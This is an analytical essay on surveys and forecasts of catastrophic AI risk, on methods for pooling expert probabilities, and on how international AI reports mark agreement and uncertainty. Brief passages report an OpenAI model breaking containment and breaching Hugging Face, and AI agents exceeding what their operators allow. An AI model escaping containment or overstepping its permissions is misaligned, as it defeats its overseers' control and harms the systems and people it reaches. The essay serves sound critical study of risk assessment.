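Other ratings had the same problem, but milder. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a very low chance because its consequences belonged under other headings. The two seem to have disagreed more about where to count harms than about AI. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, an article for MIT's business school, Slattery calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that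 creates other risks", so the 16.6% for competitive dynamics presumably includes harms that experts also counted elsewhere.

Panellists could also interpret "responsible" in different ways. Saeri and colleagues defined it as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. One panellist rated regulators as minimally responsible for fraud, reasoning that judges aren't responsible for crimes. That panellist may well have agreed with everyone else that regulators ought to do more.

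### Are the probabilities too high?

Saeri and colleagues list several reasons the ratings might be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The participants also rated only the risks they specialise in. They are not trained forecasters, and in earlier research, subject experts often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records did.

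They defend this by saying that comparing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters don't have. This is a fair reason to trust the panel's ranking more than its percentages, because the ranking would stay the same if every expert overestimated by the same factor. But a different group rated each risk, and some groups may be more prone to worry than others. The question about top concerns partly checks for this, because every expert could choose from all 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks, along with power centralisation, came near the top on both measures. Overreliance on AI came eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity.

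Saeri and colleagues also compare their results with forecasting tournaments, where estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The panel's figure for dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times higher. But the tournaments used a far stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths instead of 1 million, and financial losses could also meet the panel's definition. We can't tell from these numbers how much of the gap is due to the definitions and how much to the people. A survey that asked both groups to use both definitions would show that.

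Saeri and colleagues write that their results are consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is only loose agreement, because 2% and 20% are within an order of magnitude of each other. The forecasting question they cite is also about a different outcome, whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion.

Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group behind the study, made a stronger comparison in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), saying that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at this level as intolerable. That is surely true of a 10% chance of a million deaths. It is less clear for a 10% chance of $100 billion in losses across the world economy over five years, which is the least demanding way to meet the definition. Safety engineers can also check many of their estimates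 against records of failures. Saeri and colleagues describe the panel's figures as summaries of belief, not "calibrated real-world frequencies".

None of this shows that the risks are small. If the true probability for dangerous capabilities were a tenth of the panel's estimate, it would still be about 2% in five years. The experts also gave their last ratings in November 2025, and they might give higher figures now. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the study in July 2026, a week after the news that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Only another round of ratings would show whether the panel's estimates have risen.

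Much of the sharpest criticism of the survey came from panellists, in comments that Saeri and colleagues published. There seems to have been less debate outside the panel. Slattery wrote about the study on the Effective Altruism Forum in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. The copy he posted on LessWrong, where people discuss AI risk at length, had no comments. The study has 188 co-authors, according to Burnham, but a core team of only five. Many of the others were apparently panellists, so their names aren't a separate endorsement of the results.

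### How the results changed in the retelling

International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) stated in its headline that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The 21.5% behind this claim is the mean probability the experts gave for catastrophic harm from such capabilities, not the share of scientists who think it possible. If every expert had answered 21.5%, the mean would be the same and all of them would have thought a catastrophe possible. The headline also changed the event being estimated from catastrophic harm to AI developing the capabilities.

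Axios kept the probability, but its opening sentence described harm "that could kill millions", and it mentioned the financial route to catastrophe only further down. It also reported that the five risks in the table stood out for their higher probabilities, although misalignment and governance failure had higher probabilities than false information.

For 18 of the risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was above 10%, and the averages for weapons and for dangerous capabilities were about twice that. Some reports merged these averages into one figure. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, gave "10% odds" of catastrophic harm from rogue or weaponised AI by 2030, but no such estimate exists. The 18 averages can't be combined into a total because the risks overlap and share causes, and MIT Sloan warned against adding them up.

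In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Noetel said the experts saw "at least" a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. The figure is defensible as a minimum, because the chance of some AI catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of one particular kind, but people can easily drop the words "at least" when they repeat it.

The claim that experts agree goes furthest beyond the data. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a "rare agreement among AI experts" that an engineered pathogen is the worst danger, then cited the study as evidence that "the experts aren't hedging". The reporters based the claim of agreement on their own conversations with AI leaders. The survey has no separate figure for pathogens, which fall under categories that also include cyberattacks and persuasion. Its experts also divided 100 points among five outcomes,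 which is a form of hedging. Burnham more accurately described the Delphi method as a way to reach clearer areas of both agreement and disagreement.

The researchers' own summaries also have this problem. Saeri and colleagues conclude that "expert consensus" points towards ways to reduce the risks, but their evidence is the fall in average severity under mitigations, for which they had set no consensus threshold. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's results page, says experts "point to" three implications: stronger controls, enforceable rules for developers, and international coordination. Individual panellists argued for such measures in their comments, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked the panel which measures would work or which ones governments should adopt.

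## What can be learned from probability estimates that run from near zero to near certainty?

Prominent AI researchers differ widely on how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad and as permanent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates of 99% from Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures in between, such as 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton and 46% for Paul Christiano.

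The estimates cover different events, since some are for extinction alone and others include a permanent loss of human power. Many people on lists of these estimates are known for their views on AI risk, so the lists can't show how common each view is. Measuring that requires a survey of a defined group.

### What an answer of 5% can mean

A survey would record two researchers as agreeing if each put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, even if they reached that number in different ways. Suppose one has studied the question for years. She thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build AI able to overpower humanity, a 20% chance that such an AI would try, and a 50% chance that it would succeed (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05). The other has never thought about it, feels that zero would be overconfident, and picks a small round number.

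A probability question alone can't distinguish ignorance from disagreement. If two people with no settled view pick 1% and 20%, the survey will show a large disagreement even though neither would defend their figure against the other's.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known 5% estimate comes from a survey of 2,778 researchers that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The survey team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. Each respondent answered one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

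| What the question asked about | People who answered | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points |

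An outcome caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of outcome caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable, yet its median estimate was twice as high. The groups were assigned at random, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce the 3.2-point gap between their means. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

Nearly all respondents also answered a more general question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability they gave to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. On each of the four questions, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance.

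Questions about dates were even more sensitive to wording. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116. Respondents expected machines to master every task in about 17 years when Grace and colleagues fixed the probability and asked for a year, but in 34 years when they fixed the years and asked for probabilities.

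A common objection is that people worried about AI were more likely to reply to the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, Katja Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence is that people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole group.

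That answers the objection well, since people who have barely considered a risk are unlikely to have joined the survey because of it. But it gives less reason to trust the 5% figure, because one of the options these people could choose was "I can't remember thinking about this", so at least some of the 5% answers must be guesses.

The results were fairly stable between editions. The 2022 survey had the same medians for the two extinction questions it included. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon", but it doesn't appear to have published them since.

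### Specialists and superforecasters

AI researchers know about AI, but most have no record as forecasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to compare the two kinds of expertise. The 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics or superforecasters, people who had predicted world events unusually well. From June to October, they made forecasts and tried to persuade each other, with incentives for doing both well.

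The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to a post the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of participants gave estimates from less than one in a million to 37%.

Recruitment may explain some of the gap. Many people in the effective altruism movement worry about AI, and 42% of the specialists had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

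Thirty-eight of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6%.

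This is some reason to trust the specialists more on how fast AI will improve. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides similar evidence from a different group, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes from advanced AI. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. But people who accurately predict the speed of progress can still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

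The extinction forecasts are almost impossible to check. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving to 2100, and the specialists gave it 97%. Survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03, and if humanity doesn't survive, no one will be left to check the forecasts.

Evidence from ordinary forecasting doesn't fill this gap. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which group forecasts generally matched how often events happened. But the forecasts covered periods of hours to years, not decades, and were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

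### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a panel that answers new questions roughly once a month. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the May and June 2026 round, which asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table also includes the experts' forecasts with no scenario attached, which the institute published in September.

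| Catastrophe by the end of | If AI progress is slow | No scenario given | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert estimates for the two later dates are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and the estimate for 2030 is about twelve times as high. Asking about each scenario separately helps to locate disagreement, because two experts who differ on the overall probability may give the same answers within each scenario and differ only on how fast AI will advance.

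The definition of the event matters at least as much. The same experts gave a median of 62% to a smaller disaster by 2050, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, so they aren't always less worried than the experts. The 2026 Delphi study also counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe and reported means instead of medians, which helps explain why most of its five-year estimates were above 10% rather than near 0.3%.

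Readers can easily mistake what an expert was estimating. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23% if they expected some colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the text after a reader pointed out the error.

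One question on which estimates varied widely has already been settled. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. The median was 60%, but a tenth of the experts said about 10% or less and another tenth said 95% or more. One of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved using AI in November 2026. Experts who said 95% had given this outcome more than nine times the probability given by those who said 10%, which counts in their favour, although a single event can't show who is the better forecaster. The researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had expected such a result to take 27 years.

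The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a median estimate of 6% from four leading models for an AI catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure, with a range from 1.5% to 7.5%. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Catastrophe by 2050 is not a traditional question, and Alexander writes that researchers still have to learn how far the result extends to other kinds.

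### How to combine the answers

A survey that wants a single number has to pool its experts' probabilities. With n experts who give probabilities p1 to pn, three common rules are:

- **Arithmetic mean:** (p1 + p2 + … + pn) / n.
- **Median:** the middle answer when the answers are in order, or halfway between the middle two if n is even.
- **Geometric mean of odds:** convert each probability to odds, o = p / (1 − p). Multiply the n odds together and take the nth root to get the pooled odds, O. The pooled probability is O / (1 + O).

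Suppose half the experts say 1% and half say 25%. The arithmetic mean is 13%. The geometric mean of the odds, 1/99 and 1/3, is the square root of 1/297, or about 0.058, which converts to a probability of about 5.5%.

The choice matters only because the experts' estimates differ widely. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance of several possible precursors of existential risk. Its four estimates for unexpected events not on its list were 30%, 20%, 20% and 15%.

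| Rule | Half say 1%, half say 25% | Samotsvety's four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13% | 21% |
| Median | 13% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.5% | 21% |

Samotsvety itself uses the geometric mean of the probabilities, without converting them to odds, and also gets 21%. It lists the individual answers and their range next to the result.

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the two camps has the right probability and each is equally likely to be right. The overall chance is then half of 1% plus half of 25%, or 13%. High answers raise the mean a lot, which is why the means in the AI Impacts survey were up to three times the medians.

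The geometric mean of odds treats the answers as noisy measurements of the same quantity, with errors that multiply the odds up or down. Usefully, if new evidence should triple everyone's odds, the result is the same whether the experts update before or after their answers are pooled. The order does affect the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. If two experts answer 1% and 25%, tripling their odds first gives about 3% and 50%, with a mean of 26%, while averaging first gives 13%, which rises to 31% when its odds are tripled.

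The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to answers near zero. If nine experts say 10% and the tenth says one in a billion, the pooled figure is 1.7%. A single answer of exactly zero makes the pooled figure zero, so organisers have to drop or adjust such answers.

The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are. This limits the effect of careless answers, but it also discards information if the experts who gave extreme estimates know something the others don't. The median is unstable when experts are almost evenly split. If 51 out of 100 experts say 1% and 49 say 25%, the median is 1%, but if two of the 51 switch to 25%, the median becomes 25%.

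The choice of rule for combining the estimates depends on why they differ. The arithmetic mean is easier to defend if the camps hold rival theories, and the geometric mean or the median is easier to defend if everyone is guessing at the same thing. The probabilities alone don't show which is the case.

All three rules also give a result between the lowest and highest answers, which can be too cautious when experts know different things. Suppose everyone starts at 10%, and two experts each find separate evidence that doubles the odds. Each now estimates 18%, so any average of the two is also 18%. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would estimate 31%.

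If half the experts put a risk at 1% and half put it at 25%, the arithmetic mean is 13%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 5.5%. A government that had decided to act on any risk above 10% would act on the first figure and not on the second, although both come from the same estimates. A report that gives either figure should also give the spread, so that readers can combine the estimates by whichever rule they prefer.

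Analysing forecasts of dates involves more choices. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts of the AI Impacts surveys must use judgement both to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then to combine the curves.

### Should surveys ask researchers for probabilities at all?

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think the AI Impacts survey asked the wrong kind of question. They object that it treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities reveals little about how uncertain or varied their views are and leaves them no room to describe the risk differently.

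The researchers ran their own survey in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. They included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", instead of asking for the probability of a catastrophe. One member of the team sorted a tenth of the answers into categories, and after discussion the team sorted the rest, giving each answer up to three labels.

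No single worry dominated the researchers' answers. The most common were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%), and existential risk appeared in only 3% of answers. On a separate question, 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

This result is consistent with the median of 5%, because a researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3% also depends on how the team categorized the answers. It counted "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately from "existential risk", so up to about 10% of answers expressed some worry of this general kind.

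Asking researchers what worries them most shows what they raise without prompting, which a probability question can't. But neither question can separate ignorance from disagreement. Someone who doesn't mention extinction may think it impossible, think it unlikely, or never have considered it.

The criticism that the AI Impacts survey hides how much answers varied seems to fit the headlines better than the paper. Grace and colleagues publish the spread of answers and write that the uncertainty of the future was among the things respondents agreed on most. They also warn that, as far as they know, the researchers surveyed have no unusual skill at forecasting.

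Both surveys have low response rates. AI Impacts' rate was 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for theirs, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the same survey's rate at 4%, apparently counting only the responses used in the analysis.

Grace defends asking for numbers by arguing that policymakers can't avoid guessing about the future. A government deciding whether to speed up a technology or regulate it is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, and she thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated ones. She adds that the survey refuted the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

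This is a good argument for collecting the numbers, but it doesn't justify relying on them to within a factor of two. Grace doesn't claim that it does. She calls them rough estimates that should prompt more careful analysis.

These probability estimates could be off by far more than a factor of two. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median extinction risk of 5%. Another group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

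Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5% mean a probability that small, since a person with a tiny number in mind would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. She also notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. A survey could test this directly by giving each format to a random half of a group of AI researchers.

### How a survey can record what experts don't know

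The simplest addition to a probability estimate is a range. Two experts might both answer 5%, one with a range of 4% to 6% and the other with a range of 0.01% to 40%. The organisers need to say what the range means, or experts will interpret it differently. They could define it as where experts expect their own answer to be after a year of studying the question. A panel that meets repeatedly could then check whether the answers stayed within those ranges.

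If experts give ranges for a quantity, such as the year in which AI will reach some milestone, analysts can measure ignorance and disagreement separately:

Total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose half the experts expect a milestone in 2035 and half in 2055, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Each expert's own variance and the variance between their means are both 100, so half of the total variance comes from the experts' own uncertainty and half from disagreement. If each expert's standard deviation were 2 years, 96% would come from disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* split the variance in its experts' forecasts this way and found that each part contributed about half. The method doesn't work for a single probability of extinction, because an expert who writes only "5%" hasn't given a range.

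Surveys can also quickly ask experts how confident they are, but confidence varies with personality as well as knowledge, as the polls of economists suggest. Questions about what people have read or studied may be more reliable. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight", research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A low risk estimate is more informative from someone who knows that research than from someone who doesn't.

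Written reasons show most clearly whether a probability estimate is a view or a guess, but they take time. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts survey. The panel's participants wrote over 460,000 words of explanation. In the round on catastrophes, their explanations revealed a dispute that probabilities alone would not have shown, about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

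Another approach, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, is to give experts test questions from their own field as well as the questions of interest. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert estimates a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If the expert judges their own uncertainty well, about 5% of the true values will fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest.

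A statistical test then gives each expert a calibration score, which is the probability that someone who judged their uncertainty perfectly would do at least as badly by chance. With 20 test questions, the scores fall quickly.

| True values below, in the two middle intervals, and above | Outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 of 20 | 1 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 of 20 | About 0.1 |
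| 6, 4, 4, 6 | 12 of 20 | About 0.000001 |

The organisers multiply each expert's calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so an expert can't score well by giving uselessly wide ranges. The product is the expert's weight, except that experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The pooled forecast is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' forecasts.

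For AI risk, the difficulty is choosing the test questions, and the persuasion tournament suggests that the results depend heavily on that choice. Weights based on all 38 resolved questions would probably have been similar for specialists and superforecasters, and would have left the gap on extinction about the same. Weights based only on the Olympiad and other AI benchmarks would have favoured the specialists and raised the pooled risk. No set of test questions can include past human extinctions, so the organisers would have to decide which kind of accuracy is relevant before measuring who has it.

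## How do international AI assessments mark agreement, dispute and missing evidence?

Surveys record each expert's answer separately, so anyone with the data can see how far the experts differ. An international panel publishes one text for dozens of experts, and readers have only its wording to tell them which statements the experts accept, which they dispute and which nobody can judge yet. The *International AI Safety Report* and the United Nations panel both set out to make these distinctions in ordinary prose, without a formal scale like the IPCC's.

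### How the International AI Safety Report treats disagreement

The British government announced the report at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice summarising the project's principles, the writers should acknowledge where and why experts in the field disagree and present the debate objectively. The contributors should also work towards a consensus. If they still disagree, the report can include dissenting views but does not have to.

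A team of more than 30 people writes the report, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes for comment to nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The writers act on comments "where appropriate". Bengio and colleagues add a disclaimer that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual in the writing or advisory groups. Readers can therefore tell that a plain statement in the report has been through review, but not how many of the contributors believe it.

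An advantage of this procedure is that the writers can describe an extreme possibility that some reviewers reject, as they do with human extinction. The governments' nominees give only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content. A panel that needed everyone's approval might have to leave such a possibility out.

The experts behind the first edition of the International AI Safety Report said that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", as quoted in Knott's university lecture slides, *2025 AI Safety Report*. The introduction to the 2026 edition says only that contributors "differ on some points", and readers have to look in the chapters to find out which ones.

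### The wording of the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues define no scale of confidence or likelihood in their account of their methods. They do use some recurring phrases.

| Kind of finding | Typical wording | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | "well-documented", "actively using" | AI-generated material for scams; criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks |
| Disputed | "experts disagree", "varies greatly" | The likelihood of loss of control; future job losses |
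| Unknown | "remains uncertain", "insufficient evidence" | Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI; whether today's capabilities could grow into loss of control |
| Unclear | "mixed" | Help with biological weapons; early effects on jobs; effects of AI companions on users |

Bengio and colleagues' treatment of loss of control shows that an assessment can mark both dispute and missing evidence well without a scale. They attribute disagreement among experts to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how the systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Separately, they say that the evidence is insufficient to determine whether today's capabilities and tendencies would lead to loss of control in future.

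The assessment cites six works for the view that human extinction is plausible and four for the view that such catastrophes are implausible. These citations show that both views have published defenders, but not how many experts hold each view. "Some experts" and "others" could describe an even split or a small minority.

The word "mixed" is less helpful because it covers three different situations. On biological weapons, early studies found that AI gave people little or no extra help, and a more recent one found substantial help. The models had improved between the studies, so the results may not conflict. On jobs, the studies that seem to conflict cover different groups of workers. On AI companions, research is at an early stage, though some studies report more loneliness among frequent users. A GRADE reviewer would have to say in each case whether the studies conflict and whether something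 explains the difference.

The word "plausible" has a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues write that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Since those three possibilities cover nearly everything that could happen, the sentence doesn't help a government decide which to prepare for first. They partly make up for this by including forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios.

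Each chapter on a risk also has a passage headed "Evidence gaps", which is probably the report's most useful device for this purpose because it shows why evidence is missing. For jobs, there is little data on which workers use AI, though statistical offices could collect it. For biological weapons, more funding alone won't fill the gap, because the most direct experiments might break the law or international treaties, and developers withhold some results that could be dangerous to publish. Governments may also hold classified evidence, so the public evidence could be insufficient even though some officials know more.

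### What the UN panel's agreement covers

The United Nations panel must document disagreement as well as consensus. Its members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous") with the findings of the *Preliminary Report*, and add that no member is expected to endorse every point. Because this agreement covers the document as a whole, readers cannot tell a sentence that all 40 members accept from one that 25 accept.

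The members mark some disputes. They write that forecasts of AI's economic effects span an order of magnitude, from less than 1% extra productivity over ten years to a full-automation scenario in which output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. They attribute much of the difference to assumptions about how quickly people will adopt AI and whether it will create new kinds of work.

In other places the wording is inconsistent. The United Nations panel refers in its main text to "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes", but in a box on elections it says that some experts associate recent cases with AI-enabled interference and others contest this. A reader who saw only the first passage would think the matter settled. If the panel's members had needed to grade the claim, they would probably have noticed that the two passages call for different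 grades.

The UN panel makes a firmer claim about loss of control than Bengio's report does. It says that the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't adequately manage this. It doesn't mention that experts disagree about the likelihood. The difference may partly be one of definition, since Bengio's report discusses only the most severe cases, while losing control of one agent could be a much smaller event. Without a definition or a grade, readers can't tell whether the UN panel reached a different conclusion or was describing a different risk.

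The two documents are also not independent. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, two of its other members were senior advisers to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and the panel cites that report repeatedly. A statement that appears in both therefore has less support than if two unconnected groups had reached it.

### Seven areas without confident conclusions

The United Nations panel ends its report by listing seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". It doesn't classify them, but its reasons suggest what kind of problem each one is.

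| Area | Reason the panel gives | Probable kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of whole economies | Forecasts rest on different assumptions, and current data mostly measure savings on existing tasks | Dispute and missing evidence |
| Jobs | Economies can create new work, but it may not be widespread or good | Mostly missing evidence |
| Biological and chemical misuse | The extent of the risk is poorly understood | Missing evidence |
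| Energy, water and other resources | Nobody measures and reports them in a standard way | Missing evidence |
| The AI supply chain | Its full impacts need more investigation | Missing evidence |
| Laws and other governance measures | Evidence of their effects is thin | Missing evidence |
| Individual and social effects | Studies capture moments, not effects that build up | Missing evidence |

Sorting the areas this way would help governments because the remedies differ. Companies could start reporting their energy and water use in a standard form now, but nobody can quickly produce a study of how ten years of chatbot use affects a society. More data on existing tasks would do little to settle economists' disagreement about how much new work there will be.

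The panel calls these "example areas", so a topic's absence from the list doesn't mean that the evidence on it is good. The whole report omits military uses of AI because the General Assembly excluded them from the panel's mandate. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts from their 2026 edition to concentrate on newer risks. A government would therefore be wrong to treat a topic as minor because either document omits it.

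### Criticism of the UN panel's methods

A week after the UN panel published its findings, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it for not explaining how it had reached them. In their critique, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel presented a "smoothed broad consensus" despite its mandate to document disagreement. They want the panel to publish how it assesses evidence, how much agreement it counts as consensus and how it handles minority positions. They also ask it to use calibrated confidence language, as the IPCC already does.

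The criticism of the method seems right, and the two passages on elections support it. The panel wrote only that no member is expected to endorse every point, however, and Tucker and colleagues overstate this detail. They quote the panel as saying that "no member endorses every point", which would mean that each of the 40 members rejects at least one.

Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of inconsistency, because it warns that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models but then relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. One of their examples is the estimate of how quickly the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. This example is rather weak, because the estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A better example is the panel's account of the hacking abilities of a model called Mythos, which cites an announcement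 by Anthropic, the company that built it. The panel may have had good reasons to trust that announcement, but it doesn't give them.

The critics' other main concern is conflicts of interest. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't say how much each gave or on what conditions, and it publishes no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues compare this with the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of such declarations, and with the IPCC, where a standing committee reviews confidential ones. They say they have no evidence of undue influence. They also disclose that Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

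The *Preliminary Report* states that panel members serve in their personal capacities, not as representatives of any government or organisation, and that the panel had full discretion over the content. This offers some reassurance, but these statements describe the members' role and don't disclose their financial interests.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written before the panel began work, recommended including notes of dissenting opinions. It also suggested that an advisory council approve the final report by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. If the panel's own 40 members had a similar rule, readers would at least know that 27 or more of them supported the text. But the proposal would also have let the council amend the wording to encourage political support, which could have made the report less independent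 of governments. Tucker and colleagues say the IPCC's sharpest independence problem is that governments approve its summaries line by line.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has time to change its methods before its next annual report. According to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, the annual report will inform a conference of governments in May 2027.

### Three claims on the IPCC's grid

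The IPCC's grid, which rates the evidence for a claim separately from the agreement about it, shows what more explicit grading could look like. The ratings below are illustrative. Neither panel made them, and a team of specialists might rate the claims differently. "Agreement" here means how far the studies and the experts who assess them support the same conclusion.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement |
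|---|---|---|
| AI has already reduced employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations | Medium | Medium |
| Current AI models make it much easier for a novice to produce a biological weapon than the internet alone does | Limited | Low |
| AI agents sometimes exceed what their operators allow on real systems (as of June 2026) | Limited | Medium |

The evidence on jobs comes from several studies that use real employment data. Besides the American finding of a decline among young workers, Bengio and colleagues cite a British study in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions. The evidence isn't robust, because most studies estimate which jobs AI could affect instead of measuring who uses it. Agreement is only medium because the Danish study found almost no effect.

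A small change to the claim would change the grade. If the claim covered only the United States, agreement would rise because the Danish study would no longer count against it, but fewer studies would remain. If the claim were that AI will greatly reduce total employment by 2050, the evidence would be limited and agreement low.

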